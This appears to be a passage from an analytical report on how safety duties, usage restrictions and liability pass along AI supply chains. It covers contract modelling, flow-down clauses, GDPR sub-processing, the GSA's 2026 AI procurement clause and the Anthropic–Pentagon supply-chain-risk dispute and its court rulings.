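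Competition probably matters less here, although it is the most visible difference between the two models. In Tsoy's simplified equations, an integrator's spending on safety does not depend on what its rivals spend. Competition does lead integrators to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take customers from the others.

Which model fits better depends on the contract. Developers commonly train an AI model first and then sell access at a price per token (a word or piece of a word), which is closer to Tsoy's timing. But an integrator might sign for three years at a fixed price that also covers later versions of the AI model. If a new version needs more checking, the integrator does the extra work and the developer is paid the same. This looks more like the game in which floors backfire, so an integrator that accepts a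 safety duty in such a contract should get one from the developer in return.

Both papers present models, and neither has data on how real developers respond when integrators take on safety duties. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that their model does not measure any existing law. Both papers assume perfect enforcement of the floors. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and treats all integrators as alike. Companies can use the models to find which contract terms might matter, but not to predict how large the effects will be.

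### What two companies can settle between themselves

Laufer and colleagues write about regulation, but they note that one can also read a pair of floors as a more detailed kind of contract than a simple revenue share. Nothing in their game requires a regulator to set the floors, so a developer and an integrator can write both into one agreement. The developer might promise that no more than a stated share of test notes will contain invented findings, and the integrator might promise a lower rate for the finished product. If a host stands between them, it has to pass both promises on.

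Both floors need enforcement. In the worked example, the integrator gains only 0.01 by breaking its promise, so a small penalty would stop it. The developer has more to gain if the integrator must reach 1.2 whatever happens, because it can then cut its effort from 0.6 to 0.1 and earn 1.19 instead of 0.84. The contract can remove this incentive by releasing the integrator from its floor whenever the developer misses its own. The integrator would then go back to adding 0.5, and the developer could earn at most 0.75 by cheating, which is less than the 0.84 it earns by complying. A floor set by law lacks this advantage because it would normally bind the integrator even if its supplier had done nothing.

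More ambitious floors are harder to enforce. With floors of 1 and 2, the integrator gains 0.25 by stopping early, so the penalty has to be larger. The companies also need a way to measure safety. An error rate on an agreed set of recorded consultations would work, but a promise to use "reasonable efforts" would leave them arguing about whether anyone had broken it.

In Tsoy's model, the developer also invests more in safety when integrators pay a fixed subscription than when they pay per token. A per-token fee raises the integrator's cost for each sale, so the integrator loses more than the developer receives, which reduces the developer's return on safety work.

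Moving liability from one company to the other may achieve less than it appears to. Tsoy finds that if the law transfers part of the integrators' liability to the developer without increasing the total, the developer raises its fees to match, and everyone's safety investment and profit stay the same. This result holds only if the companies can bargain over both the fee and the integrator's safety work. A small integrator that has to accept standard terms cannot do this, so the wording of the liability clause still matters to it.

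A good bilateral contract can be enough when a safeguard benefits only the two companies that negotiate over it, so the game does not show that the whole chain needs one agreement.

### Safeguards that many buyers share

Many upstream safeguards help more than one buyer. Suppose ten integrators build clinical software on the same model, and the developer could retrain it to stop inventing examination findings. This would cost 120,000 and save each integrator 20,000 in checking and complaints. The retraining is worth doing because it would save 200,000 in total, but no single integrator would pay 120,000 to save 20,000.

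The developer could pay for the work itself and try to recover the cost through higher fees. If it captures half of each integrator's benefit, it collects 100,000, which is 20,000 less than the work costs. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. As a group, the integrators would be willing to pay the developer to do more, but separate fee negotiations do not produce that payment.

A developer with all the bargaining power could still have to leave some of the gain to others. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) analyses one central party that makes separate take-it-or-leave-it offers to many others, when each deal also affects those outside it. The most the central party can earn is the total gain to everyone, minus what each of the others would get by refusing while the rest accepted. If the others would still benefit after refusing, the central party has to leave them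 that benefit, but it can reduce the amount by supplying less.

In the case of the ten integrators, the retraining can be divided into ten equal steps. Each step costs 12,000 and is worth 2,000 to each integrator, or 20,000 in total. The developer offers each integrator a contract to pay for one step. An integrator that refuses still gets the other nine steps, so its own contract is worth only 2,000 to it. No integrator will pay the 12,000 that a step costs, so the developer does none of the retraining, even though each step would have produced a net gain of 8,000.

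Segal proves this for a broad class of cases, including those where the total gain depends only on the total amount supplied. Separate public offers lead to too little of the good, or at best the right amount, when outsiders benefit, and to too much when outsiders are harmed. AI supply contracts are often confidential, but for a shared good whose benefit grows in proportion to its size, secret offers lead to the same result as public ones.

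The simpler of the two solutions is to exclude integrators that do not pay. If the developer can offer the retrained model only to those that do, each will pay up to 20,000 for it, and the work goes ahead. This suits optional extras, such as a special filter or more detailed logs. It is much less suitable for basic safety, because integrators that refused to pay would go on selling software that the developer knows how to improve, and patients would bear the risk.

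The other way is for the developer to ask each of the ten integrators for 12,000 and do the work only if all of them sign. Any integrator that refuses gives up a net gain of 8,000, so each has a reason to accept. Segal shows that this kind of offer leads to the efficient outcome. Segal's result is the strongest economic argument for a multilateral agreement over separate contracts, because the offer makes each company's obligation depend on what the others do.

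### The free-riding objection

Unanimity becomes impractical as the group grows. Suppose each integrator has a 2% chance of failing to reply, perhaps because the offer went to someone who has left the company. With ten integrators, all will sign about 82% of the time, but with two hundred, all will sign less than 2% of the time. The agreement therefore has to go ahead without some signatures, and each company can then hope that its own will be among those missing. Segal proves that, under certain conditions, with many small parties and a little of this randomness, each party acts as if it cannot affect the total, and the inefficiency returns.

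Free-riding can undermine voluntary membership even in a small group. Suppose the ten integrators share the cost equally and the agreement continues if one leaves. With all ten in, each pays 12,000 for a net gain of 8,000. A company that leaves pays nothing and still gets the 20,000 benefit, while the remaining nine each pay about 13,300. The others have the same reason to leave. With seven members, each pays about 17,100 and has a net gain of less than 3,000. With six, the net gain is zero, and if one more leaves, the other five will not pay for the work. A multilateral agreement therefore needs entry rules that make staying outside unattractive.

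The developer can sometimes avoid the problem with bilateral contracts. It already deals with all ten integrators, directly or through hosts, so it can retrain the model and raise everyone's price by 12,000. An integrator that refuses loses the entire model, which is a much stronger threat than losing one safeguard. This also relies on exclusion, but it leaves no integrator using a less safe version. The approach works if the integrators have no good alternative and believe that the improvement is real. If a rival developer sells a cheaper model without the safeguard, some integrators may switch.

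The case for a wider agreement is strongest when a duty's benefits extend beyond one developer's customers. For example, a shared set of recorded consultations for measuring how often a model's output contains invented findings would help integrators whichever model they used. No developer could recover the full cost of the set through its own prices, because its rivals' customers would benefit too.

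### Dividing the duties for the clinical notes

The check that blocks examination findings in telephone consultations helps only one integrator's customers, so a clause in that integrator's contract with the hospital is enough. A bilateral contract can also cover access to the host's logs after an accident, since each integrator mostly needs the records of its own software.

Retraining the model helps everyone who builds on it, so the developer should carry that duty, for a price that covers the work. In the same contract, each integrator should agree to a minimum safety standard for its finished product. If only the integrators promise a maximum error rate, the developer may leave more of the work to them. The developer should also notify customers of model changes. Sending every customer the same notice costs little, so standard terms can cover this duty.

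The developer can test the model on medical conversations once for all its customers, and integrators that use different developers' models could share the cost of the test recordings. The hospital should keep the duty to check the finished notes, but a contract that relies on doctors to catch most errors gives the developer and the integrator a reason to leave more errors in.

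## Passing usage restrictions down a chain of contracts

A developer that requires doctors to check AI-written notes usually has no contract with the hospital that employs them, so it puts the requirement in its acceptable-use policy and holds its own customers responsible for what happens further down the chain. The published terms of developers and hosts show where such a requirement can weaken before it reaches the hospital.

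### Who signs with whom

In the four-company example, the developer contracts only with the host, but real hosts often shorten the chain. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* gives the terms for each outside model that AWS offers through Bedrock. Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, sell their own models there, so an integrator that uses one accepts the developer's terms directly. AWS itself sells some other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and has the integrator agree to the licence that comes with each. In both cases the integrator receives the developer's restrictions in their original wording, so the restrictions are more likely to be lost or changed in the contract between the integrator and the hospital.

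The integrator must also follow the host's rules. AWS's responsible AI policy, for example, covers third-party models and forbids customers to use them, or let others use them, for purposes such as deception or unlawful tracking. The integrator then has to pass on two lists of forbidden uses, which may differ.

### The parts of a usage clause

The clause first lists the uses it restricts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* combines outright prohibitions with conditions on high-risk uses, without excluding any whole industry. Prohibitions are easier to pass on than conditions. Stability AI, for instance, forbids Bedrock customers to use its image models for medical advice, and a hospital can comply by not using them for that purpose. A duty to have a doctor review every suggested diagnosis takes daily work, and staff can easily skip it when a clinic runs late.

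Developers differ in how strictly they hold a customer responsible for its users. Anthropic (2024) asked customers on Google's cloud to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied with the policy. An integrator that had explained the policy to the hospital and followed up complaints could probably have met that standard even if the hospital broke the policy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are now stricter and allow the customer "and its Users" to use the service only in line with the policy.

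In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI made customers promise not to "permit" users to break its policies, which left room to argue about breaches the customer didn't know about. (A new version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.) Cohere's terms on Bedrock avoid that argument by counting any breach by a user as the customer's own. The customer must also report the breach to Cohere immediately and follow Cohere's instructions.

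None of these clauses expressly requires the integrator to write the policy into its contract with the hospital. They make the integrator responsible for the hospital's conduct but do not specify how to control it. OpenAI's *Service Terms* come closer to a true flow-down clause for synthetic voices, because the customer must require its end users to comply with the rules.

A developer that wants more certainty can require the integrator to impose terms "no less protective" than the developer's. The integrator may then use its own wording, as long as the hospital's duty is at least as strict. All three developers apply a standard of this kind to confidential information, but not to their usage policies. The recipient may share confidential information only with people under similar obligations. Under such a standard, somebody has to compare the two texts and decide, for example, whether "appropriate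 clinical oversight" is less protective than "review by a qualified professional". Copying the exact wording is safer for restrictions that matter.

The wording also has to be precise enough to copy. AWS's terms for police use of facial recognition are a good example. If an identification could affect someone's civil liberties, the terms require an appropriately trained person to make the decision after independently examining the evidence. A hospital contract could describe a doctor's review in much the same way.

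Monitoring depends on who can see prompts and outputs. Cohere receives usage figures from the host but sees neither. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic likewise has no access to Bedrock customers' prompts and outputs, except those of designated "Covered Models", which it may retain and review. Anthropic seems not to use this right fully on Bedrock, where AWS does not pass retained text to developers. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS retains only the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, while for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it generally retains everything.

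The three main contracts do not give the developer a general right to inspect a customer's records or premises. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable requests for information, including about how they use the service. An integrator can answer such a request about the hospital only if its contract with the hospital requires the hospital to reply.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement rules out third-party rights, so a hospital could not enforce OpenAI's promises to an integrator. But AWS lets Microsoft, as a third party, enforce certain terms on the use of Microsoft's software. The integrator's contract could similarly let the developer enforce the review requirement against a single hospital, which would be less drastic than cutting off the integrator. The hospital could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a right to notice of model changes that it can enforce against the developer.

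The remaining terms set how quickly the developer can act and how much each side risks.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, 2025 agreement | Cohere, on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the rules | Take effect after 30 days, or at once if the law has changed | The policy version is generally the one in force at the latest order or renewal | The developer can amend the agreement on 30 days' notice |
| Suspension | If the developer reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking the rules | For a breach by a user, the developer first asks the customer to suspend that user | Through the host, normally after 14 days to correct a material breach; sooner if there is a serious risk |
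| Third-party claims the customer must cover | Claims about its users' inputs or about uses that break the policy | Claims about breaches, content or the customer's application | Claims about breaches, data or use of the model with the customer's application |
| Usual limit on the developer's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 6 months' payments or $500, whichever is greater |

### One restriction on its way to the hospital

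Suppose the note software suggests diagnoses, and the developer's policy requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations. Anthropic's policy has contained such conditions for years, but their scope has changed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied them to particular uses with a higher risk of harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* of 2025 limited them to outputs that reach consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the version in force since 12 November 2026 requires qualified human review of AI recommendations in medicine and several other fields. The ConductAtlas summary mentions no exception for business customers.

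The integrator receives this requirement unchanged when it accepts the developer's terms. AWS also cautions that its AI services are not medical devices and are not intended for clinical decisions "by themselves". This caution is consistent with review by a doctor, but does not specify who must review what.

The wording may then change in the next contract. The integrator's lawyers, using their usual template, write that the hospital will "maintain appropriate human oversight". A hospital could read this as allowing a manager to check fifty notes a month, although the developer wanted a clinician to check each recommendation before anyone acted on it.

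Copying the policy word for word would avoid paraphrasing it, but the copy may go out of date. If the integrator attached the 2025 wording, the hospital may have no duty to review, because the software's output goes to doctors, not consumers. The integrator has owed the developer a review since November, but in that case could not demand one from the hospital. Companies do freeze terms this way. The reseller Carahsoft publishes a version of Anthropic's terms that fixes the service-specific rules at the start date of the order. Databricks, another host, keeps its own copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, which it would have to replace whenever OpenAI changed the original.

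A clause can also be missing. Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to run its evening clinic, and the contractor's doctors use the software under the hospital's account. The hospital signed that contract before it bought the software, so the contract doesn't require those doctors to review the software's suggestions.

Even a perfectly drafted clause may fail because nobody sees the breach. If a doctor signs each note two seconds after it appears, the host sees the same kind of text as it would from a careful clinic. The developer sees no more than the host, and often less. The integrator could notice, but only if it has built its software to record how long each note stays open and whether the doctor changes anything, and if the hospital has agreed to that data collection.

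### The integrator in the middle

A small integrator has to accept the developer's and host's terms, while a large hospital group may insist on its own. If the hospital group does, the integrator makes promises to it that no supplier has made to the integrator. Few customers can make a developer change its policy, although a government may be able to.

Liability limits are the clearest case. Suppose an integrator pays €240,000 a year for a model, in equal monthly amounts, and accepts liability to the hospital of up to €5 million. After the developer updates the model, the notes start to leave out allergies, and the hospital claims €1 million. The integrator could recover at most €240,000 from the developer under Anthropic's limit and €120,000 under Cohere's. Mistral's terms on AWS set the limit at four months' payments or €10,000, whichever is lower, which here is €10,000. The integrator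 would first have to show that the developer had broken the contract, which is difficult when the developer supplies the model "as is" and promises nothing about accuracy. Mandatory law may override some of these limits.

None of the three developers in the table caps what the integrator may owe the developer under the integrator's indemnity. OpenAI's and Cohere's wording is especially broad because it can cover claims about the integrator's application even when nobody has broken the usage policy.

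The integrator also has little control over when it loses access to the model. It may promise a hospital three years of service, but Anthropic can end its contract with the integrator on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. If one hospital misuses the software and Anthropic suspends the integrator, the integrator may owe compensation to every other hospital that loses the service.

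Promises about data are vulnerable in the same way. A hospital may require that no supplier store what its patients say or write. AWS offers certain customers zero retention for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, after which it will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. An integrator that has relied on this offer could break its promise to the hospital on 1 January without changing anything. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also lacked the "Covered Models" clause, which now overrides Anthropic's own zero-retention commitments, so a lawyer who checked the documents that month would not have seen it.

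Some upstream terms stop the integrator from giving the hospital safety evidence. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers request its security audit report once a year, but classed the report as confidential and did not let them share it with their own customers. Cohere's terms forbid using the service for "benchmarking", so an integrator that wants to measure how often the model invents examination findings should get written permission first, even if the clause is aimed at competitors.

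The integrator can reduce this exposure in several ways. It can promise the hospital only what it controls, such as the check on telephone consultations, and commit only to testing the model's behaviour and reporting on it. It can keep a second model ready in case it loses access to the first. It can also buy insurance for the difference between the two liability limits, or charge the hospital for carrying the risk. If the hospital insists on a promise that the integrator cannot get from its suppliers, the integrator should at least know how much it could lose.

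### What the GDPR adds to copied terms

European data protection law has a stronger rule for chains of contracts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is normally the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use patients' data. The integrator is the processor, which handles the data for the hospital, and the host is a sub-processor. Article 28(4) requires the integrator to impose on the host the same data protection obligations it owes the hospital. If the host fails to meet them, the integrator remains fully liable to the hospital.

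Suppose the host promises to delete recordings after 30 days and does not. If the integrator had only promised to copy the deletion clause into the host's contract, it would have kept its promise. The hospital could not sue the host in contract because of privity, and the integrator, having lost nothing, would have little reason to sue. Article 28(4) lets the hospital claim from the integrator, which then has its own loss to recover from the host. The integrator also bears the loss if it forgot or weakened the clause, so it has good reason to choose its suppliers carefully and check on them.

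The GDPR also requires the hospital's authorisation for sub-processors. If the hospital has given a general authorisation, the integrator must tell it about planned changes so that it can object. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, customers have 30 days to object to a new sub-processor, and if the parties cannot resolve the objection, either may end the affected services. An integrator that also gives its hospitals 30 days will receive some objections too late to pass on, so it should give them perhaps 20 days.

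Usage policies already contain half of this arrangement. Cohere treats a user's breach as the customer's own, so the integrator is responsible to the developer for the hospital's conduct, much as a processor is responsible to the controller for a sub-processor's. But the standard terms do not make anyone responsible to the hospital for the developer's conduct. Article 28(4) does so only for data protection, which excludes most model testing and warnings about faults. A hospital could ask for a similar clause on safety, making the integrator liable for its suppliers' safety duties. The clause would protect the hospital only up to the amount the integrator could pay, and a small integrator might have to refuse it.

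### What the power to cut off access achieves

The best argument for a bilateral chain is that each company can adapt a general rule to its customers. If the developer requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations, for example, the integrator can build software that will not file a note until a doctor has opened each suggestion and accepted or rejected it. A text written for every industry could not go into that much detail.

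Chains also build on existing contracts, and a developer can change its rules for thousands of customers within 30 days. Because the supplier controls access, it can act on a suspected breach without going to court or proving a loss.

Suppliers sometimes use this power. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had used its technology to build a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A political group supporting Phillips had commissioned the bot, and OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning. OpenAI could therefore stop a use by a group further down the chain. But it acted after The Washington Post had reported on the bot, so the case is poor evidence that OpenAI's own monitoring would have found it.

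Developers have also published reports on accounts they banned for hacking, fraud and propaganda. In many of these cases, the prompts revealed the misuse. A hospital that has stopped reviewing diagnoses is much harder to detect, because its prompts look normal. There is also little evidence on how often suppliers enforce such conditions against business customers. AWS's account of abuse detection on Bedrock, for example, gives no figures for inquiries or suspensions. The threat of suspension probably works better against forbidden content than against careless use of permitted content.

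Suspension can also be too severe to use. A developer may hesitate to disable software in fifty hospitals because one of them has broken a rule, and the hospitals may know this. OpenAI's 2025 agreement sensibly provides for suspending the individual user first, but this requires the supplier to tell users apart. If all fifty hospitals share one integrator account, the host may see only the integrator. Separate identifiers for each hospital would allow a narrower suspension without revealing patients' names. A company that loses access may switch to a model it can download and run itself, where the developer cannot cut off access.

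### A drafting checklist

The integrator can use this list to draft its contract with the hospital and, once the software is in use, to notice when a clause is failing.

| Clause | What to write | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted uses | Attach the exact restriction and explain what it means in the clinic | Staff ask whether checking a sample of notes is enough |
| Duty to pass terms on | List everyone who must accept the restriction, including contractors who share an account | Someone is using the software without having accepted the terms |
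| "No less protective" standard | Allow new wording for routine terms, but require identical wording for critical ones | One contract requires "review" and the next only "oversight" |
| Policy changes | Tell the hospital within five days, and apply the new version on the date it binds the integrator | The hospital's copy has an older date than the developer's |
| Monitoring | Name the company that checks each restriction and the data it will use | Doctors sign long notes within seconds, or nobody can say how long they take |
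| Information and audit | Give the hospital less time to reply than the integrator has, and use an address that someone reads | The host's inquiry is still unanswered when its deadline passes |
| Suspension | Identify each hospital separately, suspend the one in breach first, and agree on a backup procedure | One hospital's breach stops the software everywhere |
| Direct rights | Let the developer enforce named restrictions against the hospital, and the hospital enforce its right to notice | A company learns of a breach but has no contract it can act on |
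| Responsibility for others | Make the integrator answer for its suppliers' safety duties, up to an amount it can pay or insure | The integrator owes the hospital more than it could recover or pay |

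## When the customer sets the terms: the US government's AI clause

A private hospital usually has to accept its suppliers' terms, but the US government buys enough software to write its own and make contractors impose them on other companies in the chain. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, did this for AI with a clause numbered GSAR 552.239-7001. Procurement lawyers say such a clause "flows down" to subcontractors, which in an AI supply chain means it moves upstream, from the customer to the integrator and on towards the host and the developer.

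### Three versions in seven months

The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It made the contractor, the company that signs with GSA, responsible for every "service provider". A service provider was anyone outside the contract who directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not they were a subcontractor. An integrator could therefore have been responsible for a developer it had no contract with.

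The draft also required the contractor to license the system to the government for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". It did not require anyone to retrain a model, so refusals learned in training could presumably stay, but a separate filter enforcing the developer's acceptable-use policy would have had to be removed. People could read government data only if the service or an incident strictly required it, which might have ruled out the human review that Anthropic requires for some models on Bedrock.

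Parts of the draft would be worth copying into a private contract. For example, the draft required the contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version of a model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. A hospital that wants to compare error rates before an update could ask for the same.

GSA published a redraft in June. According to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the redraft dropped the broad licence and gave contractors notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government could terminate for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the move from a ban on foreign AI to screening by risk. The redraft also defined four roles, which PubKGroup lists as developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. The contractor had to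 pass the relevant duties to any subcontractor in one of these roles, so a developer could owe duties simply because it had built the model.

The final version removed the four roles and attached the duties to government data instead. It took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that contracting officers may use such changes early and add them to existing contracts. GSA also planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of approved suppliers, on 6 November. This puts the same text into many two-party contracts at once, but the contractors still owe duties only to the government, not to one another.

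| | March draft | June redraft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered besides the contractor | All service providers, direct or indirect | Subcontractors in four named roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screened according to risk | Restrictions remain, but contractors need not pass them on for fully open models or open-source components |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance problems are solved | Until performance problems are solved | At any time |
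| Decommissioning costs the contractor may owe | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

### How the final clause works

If a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs buys the note-writing software through GSA, the integrator is the contractor. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. If the integrator only used a chatbot in its own office, the clause would not remain in the contract.

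The integrator must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. A supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it provides something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The host clearly qualifies. The developer's status could vary by sale. It qualifies if the hospital's text reaches its servers, but apparently not if the host runs the model and doesn't share the text with the developer, as with AWS on Bedrock.

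The integrator must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors when it selects and supervises them. The March draft made it responsible for its suppliers' compliance no matter how careful it had been, much as a processor is under the GDPR. The final wording gives more weight to how careful the integrator was, although it remains responsible for implementing the clause. It can prove compliance with the clauses it has passed on, its subcontractors' signed statements and a record of its checks. This evidence is mostly paperwork and shows little about what the suppliers do.

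The government can also run its own automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, which should reveal more about how it behaves. But the tests can also cover "unsolicited ideological content", so a customer powerful enough to impose safety duties can use the same clause to impose its politics. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA cut most of that language, but Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports continuing unease. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

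There are two deadlines for reporting problems to the government. Under one, the integrator has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer. This deadline does not guarantee that every dangerous error is reported, because some, such as an allergy missing from a clinical note, may not violate the clause.

The other deadline is for reporting changes to the model. The FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a duty to report within seven calendar days any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the output less accurate. An integrator selling to the government may not know about such a change unless the developer reports it, so it should ask its suppliers for notice within a day or two.

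The clause also treats two kinds of downloadable model differently. A "fully open" model is one whose architecture, parameters, code and training data are all available for inspection. An open-weight model, as GSA defines it, is one whose parameters are published but whose training code and data are not. Contractors do not have to pass the restrictions on foreign control to suppliers of fully open models, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data but cannot reconstruct an open-weight model's data from its weights. It is less clear whom the contractor should pass the restrictions to when an open-weight developer has no contract with anyone in the chain and never handles government data. The contractor may have to check the model's origin itself.

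### Should duties follow the data or the model?

"Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, chief external affairs officer at Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes open models. He argued that the June redraft would have shut some open models out of federal contracts by placing duties on their publishers that they could not have met, since they might never receive any government data (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). PSC likewise called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

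The trouble with this position is that if the developer does not answer for how the model behaves, the contractor must. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of a third party's AI system. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said its members cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer from having people review content. Neither objection was a request to bind developers instead. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule, and it had joined Nvidia in signing a letter defending open-weight models.

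Both complaints are reasonable, because they concern different duties. Whoever holds a patient's recordings should delete them, and a developer that never received them can't help. But the developer should explain why a new version invents more examinations, even if it has never seen the hospital's notes. The final clause assigns the first kind of duty correctly. For the second, it relies on the contractor to obtain the developer's help through an ordinary commercial contract.

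That gap could affect incentives as well as information. If the integrator is responsible for the AI model's accuracy and the developer is not, the clause resembles the one-sided safety floor that can backfire in the model by Laufer and colleagues. A better clause would place data duties on every company that handles government data, and a shorter set of duties on testing and notice of changes on developers that sell their models. Publishers who give a model away would need separate treatment.

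### What happens to the developer's restrictions

The final clause takes precedence over conflicting policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements, so it overrides an acceptable-use policy only where the two conflict. The March draft would often have conflicted with such policies, because it let the government use the system for any lawful purpose. If the law allowed the hospital to act on a suggested diagnosis without a doctor's review, the draft would have overridden the developer's rule requiring that review.

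Neither Wiley nor Will reports that the final text restored the broad licence. Without that licence, a rule that a doctor must review each diagnosis probably still applies, since nothing in the clause gives the hospital a right to skip the review. Other upstream terms are more likely to be overridden. For example, Cohere's ban on benchmarking could conflict with the government's right to test the model.

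Even where the clause prevails, it binds only the government and the contractor. Because of privity, they cannot use it to cancel rights that the developer, who has not signed it, holds under another contract. Suppose the hospital tests a Cohere model under the clause. The integrator has to allow this, but doing so may breach its agreement with Cohere, which can then have the host suspend access. The integrator should therefore get the developer's written consent to the government's terms before bidding, or choose another model.

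Some developers will agree to looser terms for government customers, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. But Anthropic kept two restrictions, and negotiations over them failed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through partner platforms from March 2025. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

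In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon demanded that it and its contractors be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

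Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not restrict the military beyond what the law requires. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He argued that no commander would want to depend on that call, and that a hostile supplier might disable or alter the model during an operation. The AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objected to a company embedding itself in military systems while keeping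 "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

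The sabotage argument looks weak on this evidence, and the government had largely retreated from it by the time of the California judgment. The argument about who decides is stronger, because elected officials are accountable for military operations in a way that a company is not. Still, a supplier that thinks its product will fail at a task has a good reason not to sell it for that use, and the Pentagon could have bought another model. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

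When bargaining fails, the customer usually just refuses to buy, but in this case the government also used its other contracts against the supplier. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. Flow-down terms of this kind can pass a safety duty along the supply chain, but here they were used to exclude a developer for insisting on such a duty. Soon afterwards, as Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes, GSA released its March draft, under which all its AI contractors would grant much the same licence that Anthropic had refused.

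The chain also made it harder for the two sides to understand each other. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the executive had raised this with a software vendor, not with the Pentagon. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A developer that cannot see how customers use its model has to ask someone, and the Pentagon counted this question as a reason for the designation. Agreeing in advance on a direct channel for such questions might have avoided that quarrel, though not the disagreement over the two restrictions.

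Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

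The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one under a 2018 procurement law to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

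On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

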